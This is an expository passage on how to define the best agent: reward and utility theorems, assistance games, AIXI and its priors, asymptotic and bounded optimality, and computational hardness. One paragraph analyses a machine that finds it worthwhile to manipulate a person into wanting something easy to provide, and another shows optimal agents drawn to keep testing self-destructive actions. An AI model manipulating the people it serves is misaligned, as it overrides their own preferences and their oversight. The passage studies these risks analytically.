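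Rewards usually depend only on the latest step. Bowling and colleagues prove that such a reward exists exactly when the ranking meets a fifth condition, which they call temporal γ-indifference. The utility function then has this form:

```
u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)
```

Here `t` is a first step, `h` is the history after it, `r(t)` is the reward for the step and `γ(t)` is a discount between 0 and 1. Putting the same step before two histories therefore multiplies the difference between their values by the discount. If two deliveries differ by 10 points and the discount is 0.9, putting the same fuel stop before each must reduce the difference to 9 points.

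Some ordinary goals break this condition. Suppose a courier can take the freeway or city roads each day and wants Tuesday's choice to differ from Monday's. The condition rules this out, because Monday's road cannot reverse how Tuesday's two roads rank on their own or break a tie between them. The designer can fix this by including Monday's road in what the program observes on Tuesday.

A dislike of varying totals can cause the same trouble. Suppose a program first receives 0 or 1 by luck and then chooses between 0 and 1. If it cares enough about a steady total, it should choose the number it did not receive, which it can do only if it remembers the first step. David Abel and colleagues show in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that no reward that depends only on the current situation can express certain tasks. They also give efficient algorithms that check whether such a reward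 exists for a given task and construct it if it does.

Other goals fail one of the original four conditions. Suppose a delivery firm wants to maximize its speed while keeping its *average* emissions at or below 100.

| Plan | Average speed | Average emissions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 90 |
| B | 80 | 120 |
| C | 50 | 60 |
| A half the time, C half the time | 50 | 75 |
| B half the time, C half the time | 65 | 90 |

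The firm prefers A to B because B breaks the limit. When it mixes each with C, both mixtures respect the limit and the one containing B is faster, so the firm prefers that one. This reversal violates independence, so no utility function can represent the firm's preferences. A limit on each delivery causes no such problem, because the designer can give a very low score to every delivery that breaks it. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals with limits on averages can violate both independence and continuity.

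The strongest disagreement is over completeness, the condition that any two options can be compared. Bowling and colleagues consider a taxi that must balance safety, punctuality and energy use, where a single number seems to leave out a lot. A reward made of several numbers can express more goals, but only by giving up at least one of the conditions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can encode only goals without incomparable options. If a passenger cannot compare safety with punctuality, the designer must either invent a trade-off or use something other than a single reward.

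### Objectives that leave room for doubt

A designer who cannot get exact preferences can ask for comparisons and fit scores to them. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

```
P(i preferred to j) = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_i) + exp(s_j))
```

Here `s_i` and `s_j` are the scores of the two options. With two options, this is the same as noisy rationality. Suppose a customer chooses freeway delivery over city roads 75% of the time, and city roads over walking 60% of the time. The odds are 3 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, so the freeway scores 1.10 higher than city roads, and city roads score 0.41 higher than walking. Multiplying the odds gives a prediction of 4.5 to 1 for the freeway over walking, which means the customer would choose the freeway about 82% of the time.

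The designer can test this prediction. If the customer chooses the freeway over walking only half the time, no set of scores fits. But a program that only looks for the best fit may not report the problem. If the job candidate chose A over B, B over C and C over A 75% of the time each, the best fit would give all three contracts the same score. An even split is also ambiguous, since it could come from indifference or from a preferential gap. If the data come from many customers, a 75% majority might mean that everyone has a mild preference or that three-quarters of them have a strong one.

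The designer can also give the robot a probability for each objective the customer might have. In an assistance game, a person and a machine both try to maximize the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The machine learns about it from what the person does and says. Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to the customer wanting speed and 0.4 to the customer wanting gentle handling, and that it loses 1 point for asking.

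| Action | Score if speed matters | Score if gentleness matters | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the freeway | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Take city roads | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ask, then take the better road | 9 | 3 | 6.6 |

A robot that acted on the most likely objective would take the freeway, the worst of the three options. If it considered both possible objectives, it would have a reason to ask which one is right.

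The expected scores depend on a common scale for the two objectives, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not provide. If the robot cannot ask, city roads score 4 and the freeway scores 2. Doubling every score in the speed column leaves the preferences they represent unchanged, but the freeway then scores 8 and city roads score 6.4. The robot also needs a model of how the customer's words and actions relate to what the customer wants. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it cannot get this model from behavior alone.

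They describe a further danger if the machine can influence the person. Suppose that leaving the person alone is worth 10. The machine could instead manipulate the person into pursuing something easy to provide, which would be worth 100 if the new pursuit counted as what the person really wants and 9.5 if it did not. If the machine thinks there is a 1% chance that it counts, manipulation has an expected value of 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5, or about 10.4, which is more than the value of leaving the person alone. In this case, the doubt about the objective that gives the robot a reason to ask also gives the machine a reason to interfere.

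### Thresholds in place of trade-offs

A less demanding approach is to state only which results are acceptable. Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015), in *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, observe that satisficing is well defined even when several measures trade off in complicated ways, while maximizing may need more information about preferences. To find the best of the job offers, the person needs a weight `w` for salary against free time. Someone who requires at least 5 for salary and 6 for free time can choose the school, which scores 5 and 7, without a weight. The law firm, the shop and the bank each fail one requirement.

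But the person still has to choose the thresholds. Raising the salary requirement to 6 leaves no acceptable job. Lowering it to 4 makes the shop acceptable, although the school is better on both counts. Small changes in the thresholds can affect the choice as much as a weight would, and the person may have no better reason for choosing a particular threshold than a particular weight. The advantage of thresholds is that people often know some limits in advance, such as the rent they must pay, even when they can't say how much money an hour of free time is worth to them.

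Reverdy and colleagues study an agent that repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards and learns from the results. An option is satisfactory if its average reward meets a threshold, which they call a free parameter that the agent must set. If the threshold is higher than the best option's average, the agent can never be satisfied, and if it lies between the best and second-best averages, only the best option is satisfactory. An agent that has not yet learned the averages cannot tell which case applies. They measure regret as the shortfall from the threshold, so every option that meets it has zero regret. An agent with a well-placed threshold therefore has no reason to keep searching for small improvements, but an agent with a low threshold can have zero regret while choosing options with poor rewards.

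### Goals that people find by acting

All of these methods assume that the agent has a goal before it acts, even if nobody can state it. James March, an organization theorist who had worked with Simon, questioned that assumption. A course handout on March's *The Technology of Foolishness* calls it "the preexistence of purpose" and lists it as the first of three articles of faith in modern society. In *Bounded Rationality, Ambiguity, and the Engineering of Choice* (1978), March pointed out that rational choice involves a guess about what an action will lead to and another about what the agent will want by then. Theories of bounded rationality had grown out of work on the first guess.

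March's evidence came largely from organizations. Cohen, March and Olsen (1972), in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, drew on studies of universities, where they found inconsistent and poorly defined goals. They argued that such an organization learns its goals by acting more than it acts on goals it already has. Solutions often come before problems. For example, a university that buys a computer for its payroll may later find uses for it that nobody had asked for.

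In a 2013 interview with Dong and Workiewicz, March said that organizations sometimes deal with conflicting goals by attending to one today and another tomorrow. He doubted that experience reliably makes behavior more intelligent, partly because "intelligent" usually means satisfying one's preferences, which is hard to judge when those preferences conflict and change. He also described a trap in learning by doing, in which people get better at whatever they practice and so come to favor it over activities that would have suited them better. A goal that someone discovers by acting may therefore depend a lot on what they happened to try first.

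Suppose someone scores an evening of piano practice at 2 and an evening of television at 5, but takes lessons anyway and a year later scores them at 8 and 3. An argmax agent using the first scores would always have chosen television. If the person had an undiscovered taste for music all along, the first scores were wrong, and an agent with a probability distribution over objectives can handle the case by treating the first lesson as an experiment. If the lessons created the taste, there was no earlier fact about it for the distribution to describe. The designer must then decide whether the earlier or the later preferences count. Counting the earlier ones rules out this kind of growth, but counting the later ones rewards a machine for giving people tastes that are easy to satisfy.

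The designer could let the objective change as the person does, but the rule for changing it would raise the same question of whose preferences to follow. Cohen and colleagues asked whether intelligence could have a meaning that does not depend on known goals. March later described one way of acting without known goals, which he called the logic of appropriateness. People ask what kind of person they are (a plumber, for example), what kind of situation they are in, and what such a person does in that situation, and then they do it without scoring the consequences.

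An economist could describe choosing appropriate acts as maximization by assigning a value of 1 to those acts and 0 to the rest. March accepted that each way of deciding can be trivially described as a case of the other, since a person might also calculate expected values because that is what sensible people do. He thought such redescription was unproductive, and believed that most people use both ways at different times.

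## Defining the best agent instead of the best act

A designer who has written an objective still has to decide which agent would pursue it best. This means comparing whole *policies*, where a policy is the rule that gives an agent's next action after any history of actions and observations. Some definitions of the best policy assume unlimited computing power, while others are limited to what a real machine could do.

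### AIXI and Legg-Hutter intelligence

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, an ideal agent for any environment that a computer program could produce. At each step AIXI acts, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It does not know which environment it is in, so it starts with a universal prior, which gives every computable environment some weight. It then follows the policy with the highest weighted average reward. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, define it in this way:

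```
Υ(π) = sum of w(ν) × V(π, ν), over all computable environments ν
AIXI = argmax Υ(π), over all policies π
```

Here `π` is a policy and `w(ν)` is the weight of environment `ν`. `V(π, ν)` is the policy's expected total reward in that environment, with later rewards discounted and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The usual weight is `2^(−K(ν))`, where `K(ν)` is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. If that program is 10 bits long, the weight is about one in a thousand. If it is 20 bits long, the weight is about one in a million.

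The score `Υ(π)` is Legg-Hutter intelligence, which Hutter and Shane Legg introduced in 2007. They took intelligence to mean the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition.

No program can compute AIXI, and in general no program can match its score. But a program can come as close as we like by storing AIXI's first moves in a table. If each step's reward counts for 90% as much as the one before, everything after step 44 makes up less than 1% of the total. A table of AIXI's first 44 moves for every possible history would therefore score within 0.01 of AIXI, although it would be far too large to build. As with the days for opening the EverBetter Wine, there is no best program, but there is a good enough one for any margin we choose.

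### How the prior decides which agent is best

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Suppose there are only two environments. In the first, pressing the left button gives a reward of 1 and pressing the right button gives 0. In the second, the rewards are reversed. If describing the first environment takes 1 bit in some language and describing the second takes 3 bits, their weights are 1/2 and 1/8. Always pressing left then scores 0.5, and always pressing right scores 0.125. In a language where the two description lengths are swapped, the scores are swapped too.

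The choice of language matters little for an agent that only predicts. When the sequence follows a fixed computable rule, changing the language changes the bound on the number of wrong predictions only by a constant. A predictor learns the right answer after every guess, but an agent that acts sees only the results of the actions it takes, so it can keep a false belief about an untried action forever. Leike and Hutter construct two priors to show how much damage this can do.

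The first is the indifference prior. Suppose an agent cares only about its first `m` steps and presses one of two buttons at each. Leike and Hutter change the language so that every program begins with `m` extra bits, one for each step. When a step's bit is 1, the environment receives the button the agent didn't press. All patterns of bits have equal weight, so the environment is equally likely to receive left or right, whichever button the agent presses. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward, which makes every policy optimal. The construction is artificial because the language has to be designed for a particular lifetime, and the proof fails for longer lifetimes.

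The second, the dogmatic prior, can make AIXI follow any computable policy, such as always taking city roads. The prior gives most of its weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward forever after the agent first deviates. Leike and Hutter give this environment a weight of `1/(1 + e)`, where `e` is a small number, and give the rest to an ordinary universal mixture. If `e` is 0.01, the punishing environment has about 99% of the weight, and deviating can be worth at most `e/(1 + e)`, or about 0.0099. If the agent expects a reward of more than 0.01 from city roads, it stays on them, even if the freeway would give 0.9.

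Experience does not correct this belief. As long as the agent obeys, the punishing environment and the ordinary mixture predict the same observations, so nothing it sees shifts weight from one to the other. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, an agent earns 1 for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly. With a dogmatic prior, it can keep following a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random. An agent that cares only about the next reward would still learn to predict well, because the threatened punishment comes later.

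These priors also undermine the intelligence score. If we measure intelligence with one prior and build AIXI with another, AIXI can score as close as we like to the lowest possible value. Under a suitable prior, any computable policy, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the highest.

Pareto optimality is a weaker standard that doesn't need weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This resembles the test for a maximal job offer, with environments in place of salary and free time. But Leike and Hutter prove that *every* policy is Pareto optimal. If a rival does better than policy `π` in some environment, the two must choose different actions after some history. We can write an environment that produces that history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes `π`'s action and 0 forever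 otherwise. The rival does worse than `π` there, so it doesn't do at least as well in every environment. This environment is computable even if `π` is not, because its program needs only one finite history and one action.

AIXI remains optimal relative to its own prior, and it learns to predict the rewards of the policy it follows, though not of policies it never tries. A natural choice of language would make the result less arbitrary, but nobody has found a convincing way to pick one. One proposal is to require short translators in both directions between the chosen language and a reference language. That would rule out the indifference prior for a long-lived agent, since one of the translators in Leike and Hutter's construction takes `m` bits. It would do little against a dogmatic prior with `e` = 0.001, which needs only 10 bits, and someone would still have to choose the reference language.

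Leike and Hutter's theorems show that anyone who calls AIXI the best agent has to defend its prior, just as anyone who calls the freeway the best road has to give a probability for the jam. The theorems do not show that AIXI would behave badly with an ordinary language, and Leike and Hutter regard their own two languages as unnatural.

### Learning to do as well as possible

Asymptotic optimality avoids the need for a prior by defining the best agent by its eventual performance. At each step, we compare the agent's expected future reward with that of the best policy *from the same point*. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap shrinks to zero, with probability 1, in every computable environment. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap's average over time shrinks to zero.

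*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) illustrates the difference with two options. One gives a reward of 1 two-thirds of the time, and the other does so one-third of the time. The strong standard requires the probability of choosing the better option to approach 1. The weak standard requires only that the fraction of times the agent chooses it approach 1. An agent that tries the worse option at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on meets the weak standard, because it makes only 10 such choices in the first 1,000 steps. It fails the strong standard because it never stops making them.

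Leike and Hutter listed strong asymptotic optimality as impossible, citing an earlier proof. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes an agent called Inq that achieves it when looking only a bounded distance ahead, and leaves open whether a more farsighted agent could. Inq explores more when it expects to learn more.

AIXI does not meet even the weak standard, because it may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two buttons. The safe button always pays 0.5, while the other either pays 0 forever or starts paying 1 at some unknown step. The agent initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to the second button never paying and 1/4 to it paying from the start, and each reward counts 90% as much as the one before. Trying the second button once at the start, then returning to the safe one if it fails, has an expected value of 0.5875, compared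 with 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent should explore.

If the agent tries the second button at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the button will never pay rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent never tries it again. If the button starts paying at step 150, the agent never finds out, even though it chose correctly given its prior.

An asymptotically optimal agent can't give up in this way, which makes it dangerous to itself. Cohen and colleagues assume that the true environment offers no way to earn nearly the maximum reward forever. They then prove that for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either cause it or eventually lose any real chance of causing it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either destroys itself or becomes unable to. They call the second outcome incapacitation,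 because an advanced agent that could not harm itself would have lost much of its ability to act. For example, a delivery robot that can't fall down stairs because it can no longer reach any would also be unable to deliver upstairs.

The proof depends on there always being another untested possibility. Suppose an agent has driven off a loading dock five times and been repaired each time. Some computable environment matches everything it has seen but gives the maximum reward forever after the sixth attempt. An agent that must do well in every computable environment cannot ignore this environment, or the one where the reward starts after the seventh attempt. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is about 0.7%. A slightly weaker version of the result holds for weakly optimal agents.

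Asymptotic optimality does not count falling into an inescapable trap as failure. If a robot is at the bottom of a lift shaft and no policy could earn any reward from there, the gap between its policy and the best one is zero. Regret measured from the start would count the fall, since a better policy would have avoided it.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more modest agent, Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. They prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking for help falls to zero. In a small simulated environment with traps and a weak mentor, Mentee outperformed both the mentor and earlier asymptotically optimal agents. The mentor's performance sets the threshold that Mentee is guaranteed to reach, and Mentee is only as safe as the mentor's exploration.

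### Agents inside their environment

So far we have treated the agent as separate from the world it acts on. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but is not part of the game. A real agent runs on a computer that its own actions could damage, and other agents may be trying to predict what it will do.

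One simple repair is to have the agent predict its own actions the way it predicts its observations. Wyeth and Hutter show that this can fail in a very easy environment, where the reward just repeats the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, the agent's predictions never settle on this pattern. However, an adversary picks the actions in their proof, and nobody knows whether the agent itself would choose such a sequence. They also show that rescaling the predictions so the probabilities add up to 1 lets the agent learn any deterministic environment.

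AIXI also can't consider environments that contain another AIXI, because it considers only computable environments and AIXI isn't computable. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found a way around this with reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that put the agent and its possible environments on the same level of computability. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to construct ideal agents that predict themselves and each other consistently.

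The agents treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do, which can change the best act even when the payoffs stay the same. Suppose two copies of a program play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If a player treats the other's choice as fixed, defecting always gives it a higher payoff. If it instead assigns probability `q` to the other making the same choice, cooperating has an expected payoff of `3q` and defecting has `5 − 4q`. Cooperating is better when `q` is above 5/7, and for exact copies `q` is 1.

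The first calculation follows causal decision theory, which counts only an act's effects. The second follows evidential decision theory, which ranks acts by how good it would be to learn that one had done them. Meulemans and colleagues argue that the second is rational for an agent that is part of its world, but defenders of causal decision theory would reply that cooperating doesn't cause the other copy to cooperate.

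Meulemans and colleagues prove that if their agents' hypotheses include the true universe, each agent's policy comes close to a best response to its own beliefs. Those beliefs start from a prior that favors short programs, so this approach still depends on a prior. It also doesn't limit computation.

### The cost of deciding how long to think

An obvious way to account for limited computation is to subtract a penalty from the score for the computation used. In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good called this type II rationality, which means maximizing expected utility after subtracting the penalty for deliberation. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian explain why this is hard to do.

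In the parcel problem with a deduction of 3 points for each option scored, an agent that has found city roads must decide whether to score another option. It could calculate the expected gain from doing so, but that calculation also takes time, and so would working out whether the calculation is worthwhile. Each decision about how long to think is a further problem, and Russell and Subramanian point out that it is often harder than the original one.

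A fixed rule stops this regress. Chess programs, for instance, limit how many moves ahead they look. Such rules work well in practice, but in some positions a different limit would give a better result. Since we know this, the rule is hard to justify if we judge each decision separately.

Othar Hansson and Andrew Mayer found a related problem for an ideal agent with unlimited resources. In *The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions*, this agent wants a short route and, other things being equal, prefers to search less. Suppose it claims to have found the best balance between the two. It must have examined every step of its chosen route. If it also examined any other step, it did not achieve the best balance, because searching only along that route would have produced the same answer with less work. If it examined no other step, it cannot know that there was no shorter route, so it cannot justify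 its claim.

Hansson and Mayer also consider two other agents. One is a robot that must deliver mail within an eight-hour day. In a large enough building, it will run out of time before it can prove its route optimal. The other has no preference about how much it searches. It avoids the paradox, but they dismiss it because it would rate a search that never ended as highly as one that did.

The paradox is a good argument against guaranteeing the best balance in each case, but it is less of a problem if we compare search methods by their average results. Suppose there are two routes, each equally likely to take 10 or 20 minutes, independently of the other. The agent must spend 1 minute examining a route before driving it.

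| Method | Average total time |
|---|---|
| Examine the left route and take it | 16 minutes |
| Examine both and take the faster | 14.5 minutes |
| Examine the left route, and examine the right only if the left takes 20 | 14 minutes |

The third method has the best average. When the left route takes 20 minutes and the right takes 10, the method takes 12 minutes in total, while going straight to the right route would have taken 11. The method falls short of Hansson and Mayer's standard, but no method can always go straight to the faster route without already knowing which it is.

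### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian apply this kind of comparison to complete programs. They start with the perfectly rational agent, whose policy has the highest expected value among all policies, and object that no machine may be able to carry that policy out. In tournament chess, a program could search until it found the best move in every position, but it would lose on time. They therefore restrict the argmax to programs that a given machine can run:

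```
l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E),   over all programs l that machine M can run
```

`V(l, M, E)` is the value of the results when machine `M` runs program `l` in environment `E`. If several environments are possible, `V` is the expected value across them. `V` already accounts for the time the program spends computing, because the environment keeps changing during that time. A program with the highest value is *bounded-optimal*.

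Russell and Subramanian give an example with three decision procedures, which we can treat as three programs for reading addresses in a mail sorter. The quick reader takes 2 seconds and is right 20% of the time, the medium one takes 5 seconds and is right 50%, and the slow one takes 7 seconds and is right 70%. The machine can run them one after another. When the deadline arrives, it uses the answer from the best reader that has finished, and it scores 0 if none has.

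| Program | Deadline at 6 s | Deadline at 8 s | Deadline equally likely at any time from 0 to 10 s | Deadline at 3 s (60%) or 8 s (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Medium | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Slow | 0 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Quick, then medium | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.32 |

With a known deadline, the best program is the most accurate reader that can finish in time. When the deadline is uncertain, it can help to have a quick answer ready. In the last column, the combined program has only the quick answer if the deadline comes at 3 seconds, but the medium one if it comes at 8, for an average of 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.32. Adding the slow reader at the end would make no difference, because it would not finish until 14 seconds.

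Russell and Subramanian also simulated a mail sorter with 40 neural networks to choose from. At the best rate of about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks performed about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. The sequence's advantage grew as arrival times became less regular.

Bounded optimality sets a standard that some program can always meet. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory has about 67 million bits, so the number of programs it can hold is enormous but finite, and a finite set of scored options always has a best one. The definition also stops the regress for the agent. The mail sorter does not have to work out whether running the medium reader is worth 5 seconds, because the comparison between programs already includes that time.

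The designer still has to find the program. Russell and Subramanian give efficient algorithms for short sequences of readers, but they expect the strict standard to be hard to meet when there are more programs to choose from. The search also takes time, so the designer, too, has to decide when to stop thinking. That decision may be easier at the design stage, since one design can be used for millions of letters.

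They also propose a looser standard, under which a program is acceptable if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it would do at least as well as any rival on the original machine. They construct a universal program that suits any deadline by running the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds in turn. With the three readers, it runs nothing, then the quick reader twice, then the slow one. On a machine four times as fast, it has the quick answer after 0.5 seconds and the slow answer after 2.75. At every moment it is at least as good as the best sequence for the uniform deadline running on the original machine. The designer needs a faster machine but no longer needs to know when the deadline will come.

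The designer must also choose the environments and their probabilities. Each column of the table represents a different choice, and the slow reader is best in one column and worst in another. Bounded optimality therefore depends on the designer's expectations, much as AIXI depends on its prior. A bounded-optimal program can make bad choices in individual cases if the time needed to avoid them would improve its results more elsewhere.

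### Judging an agent over repeated choices

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) give up the search for a single best program and ask what an agent should learn from a long series of choices. In one of their examples, an agent can take a guaranteed payoff of 0.6 or bet on a very remote binary digit of π, which pays 1 if the digit is 1 and 0 otherwise. Under standard decision theory, the agent should calculate the digit, which is almost certainly beyond any real computer. If nobody can predict the digit better than a coin toss, it seems rational to take the 0.6.

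In another example, an agent that always knows what each option is worth has no right choice. Option A is worth 0.5. Option B is worth 1 if the agent's program chooses A in this same problem, and 0 otherwise. If the agent chooses A, B is worth more, so it should have chosen B. If it chooses B, B is worth nothing, so it should have chosen A.

Their theory has the agent estimate its reward each time it chooses. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which is a program that recommends an option and states a reward for it, called its promise. A boundedly rational inductive agent must meet two conditions:

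- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it receives.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation, and may go on rejecting it only if the rewards fall further and further behind the promises in total.

Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a bet on a new digit of π and a guaranteed payment whose size varies. One hypothesis always recommends the payment and accurately promises its exact amount, so the agent must eventually estimate at least that amount. A second hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the agent's tests are unrelated to the digits, the bet pays 0.5 on average, so the agent must eventually estimate at least 0.49, and hypotheses with promises closer to 0.5 push the estimate higher. Since the agent's estimates cannot stay above its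 rewards, it has to learn to bet when the payment is below 0.5 and take the payment when it is above.

In the problem with options A and B, a hypothesis that recommends A and predicts a reward of 0.5 is always accurate, so the agent learns to choose A nearly every time without needing to know what reward B would have given. Oesterheld and colleagues don't judge agents by their regret over options not taken, partly because a deterministic agent cannot keep that regret low in this problem.

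They also show how to build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis has a balance that limits how much it can bid. The highest bidder determines the agent's choice and estimate. The program then subtracts the reward that hypothesis promised from its balance and adds the actual reward. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance every round, so even one with a bad record can eventually bid again. In one scheme, the first hypothesis gets `1/n` in round `n`. If it promises 0.8 and its recommendation yields 0.5, each test reduces its balance by 0.3. Its allowance covers about 24 tests in the first 1,000 rounds, but only about 23 more in the next 999,000.

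This gives a general way to construct an agent, which bounded optimality lacks, but Oesterheld and colleagues guarantee good behavior only in the limit. An inductive agent may choose badly for any finite number of rounds, whereas a bounded-optimal program has the best average performance available over its whole life, including its first choices. The inductive agent also needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. If those hypotheses include everything computable within a given time limit, the agent cannot run within that limit, except in special cases.

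The theory also doesn't account for lasting harm. Each round, the agent aims for the highest immediate reward, whatever the effect on later rounds. If a hypothesis keeps predicting a large reward for driving off the loading dock, the agent must keep testing it, much like the asymptotically optimal agents that Cohen and colleagues warned about.

Many different agents meet the two conditions and so count as rational by this standard, but they need not do equally well. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two such agents playing a game against each other can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each agent more than it could guarantee itself with a single fixed move. In the prisoner's dilemma above, one pair might settle near mutual cooperation and earn about 3 each per round, while another settles near mutual defection and earns little more than 1 each.

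## The cost of computing the best option

An agent can have a finite set of options, a clear objective and an exact score for every option, and still be unable to find the argmax in a reasonable time. This often happens when the options are combinations. For example, a courier with 60 parcels and a small van is choosing among possible loads, which vastly outnumber the parcels.

### Sixty parcels and one van

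A courier choosing among 60 parcels, each with a weight and a fee, wants the load with the highest total fee that stays within the van's weight limit. Computer scientists call this the knapsack problem. Each parcel is either in the load or out of it, so there are 2^60 possible loads, or about 1.15 billion billion. A computer checking a billion loads a second would need more than 36 years to check them all, and one more parcel would double the time.

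A large number of options doesn't make a problem hard by itself. Without a weight limit, the courier would have just as many possible loads but could take every parcel without comparing loads. Even with a limit, dynamic programming can find the best load quickly if the weights are small whole numbers. It solves smaller versions of the problem first and reuses the answers. For example, suppose a van can carry 5 kg and there are three parcels: A (2 kg, $3), B (3 kg, $4) and C (4 kg, $5). The table gives the highest fee for each weight limit.

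| Parcels considered | 1 kg | 2 kg | 3 kg | 4 kg | 5 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A and B | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 |

Each entry needs one comparison. For the last entry in the second row, the courier can either leave B out and earn $3, or take B for $4 and fill the remaining 2 kg for another $3, the value given in the first row. The bottom right entry, $7, is the most that any load can earn. With 60 parcels and a limit of 1,000 kg, the table has 60,000 entries, which a computer can fill in almost instantly. But if the courier measured weights so finely that the limit was 10 billion units, the table would have 600 billion entries.

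### What NP-hard means

Computer scientists call a problem easy if some algorithm always solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the input, such as its square or cube. The table method fails this test, because one more digit in the weights makes the input only slightly longer but the table ten times wider. A problem is in the class NP if an algorithm can *check* a proposed solution in polynomial time (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, *The complexity of the consumer problem*, 2021). The question "Is there a load worth at least $500?" is in NP, because checking a proposed load only requires adding up its weights and fees.

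A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would provide a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. An NP-hard problem that is itself in NP, such as the $500 question, is called NP-complete. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem. Most computer scientists believe none exists, but nobody has proved it.

Answering the $500 question means looking for a good-enough load, so satisficing can be as hard as maximizing. If the courier had a fast way to answer such questions, they could find the highest possible fee by halving the range each time. For fees in whole dollars up to $1 million, that would take about 20 questions. The search is usually easy when the aspiration level is low, but it may be hard when the level is near the maximum.

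NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and many knapsack problems are easy. According to *Solving Hard Instances from Knapsack and Bounded Knapsack Problems* (2026), two established solvers are so fast on most benchmark problems that their slowest step is often sorting the items by value per unit of weight. But hard problems can be fairly small. One benchmark has 3,240 of them, each with 400 to 1,200 items. All 263 that remained unsolved after two hours had a capacity of 10 billion, for which existing solvers must keep track of about a billion partial loads. Jooken, Leyman and De Causmaecker (2022), in *Features for the 0-1 knapsack problem based on inclusionwise maximal solutions*, found that hard problems cluster together when mapped by their features. A designer facing an NP-hard problem may therefore find a method that is fast on the inputs that come up, but should not expect it to be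 fast on every input.

### Shopping as a hard problem

Gilboa and colleagues apply the same theory to shopping. In their example, John spends a little over $3 every morning on coffee and a newspaper. He dislikes public transportation but thinks he can't afford a car. His friend Mary points out that giving up the coffee and newspaper would pay for a small car at $99 a month, and he buys one. John already knew about the cheap financing, but he had never compared the two ways of spending the money because there were too many possible bundles to consider.

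They prove that finding the best affordable bundle is NP-hard in general when products come in whole units. The proof uses shoppers who want a set of features. Say three gadgets cost $1 each and the shopper has $2. The first makes calls and plays music, the second plays music and takes photos, and the third only takes photos. If `x1`, `x2` and `x3` are the numbers bought, we can write the shopper's utility as:

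```
u = x1 × (x1 + x2) × (x2 + x3)
```

Each factor counts the gadgets with one feature, so `u` is above zero only if the shopper gets all three features. With three gadgets, it is easy to see that the shopper needs the first and either of the others. With many gadgets and features, the question of whether the shopper can get every feature becomes COVER, an NP-complete problem that asks whether a limited number of sets can include every item on a list. A method that worked quickly for every shopper would therefore also solve COVER quickly.

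The result depends on how the shopper's utility is written down. If the shopper had a list of every bundle and its utility, they could find the best bundle by reading it once, but for 60 products the list could have 2^60 rows. Gilboa and colleagues think a formula is more realistic, because people work out what a bundle is worth from what the products do.

They conclude that even the best software could not reliably prevent omissions like John's. This seems too strong for ordinary households, since the proof doesn't show that their budgets are among the hard cases. Camara (2023), in *Tractable Choice*, answers this kind of objection with the example of an algorithm that takes a minute on 99% of problems and a year on the rest. A person could sensibly stop it after a minute and, if it had no answer, choose something less than optimal. But standard definitions of rationality require the best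 choice every time, so Camara thinks the objection is to those definitions.

In *A revealed preference approach to computational complexity in economics*, Echenique, Golovin and Wierman (2011) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that computational limits have no empirical consequences for the theory of the consumer. As Camara explains, if a finite record of purchases fits some utility function, it also fits one that is easy to maximize. The two results are compatible because a shopper with a particular utility function may face a hard problem even if an economist who sees only the purchases can explain them equally well with an easier function.

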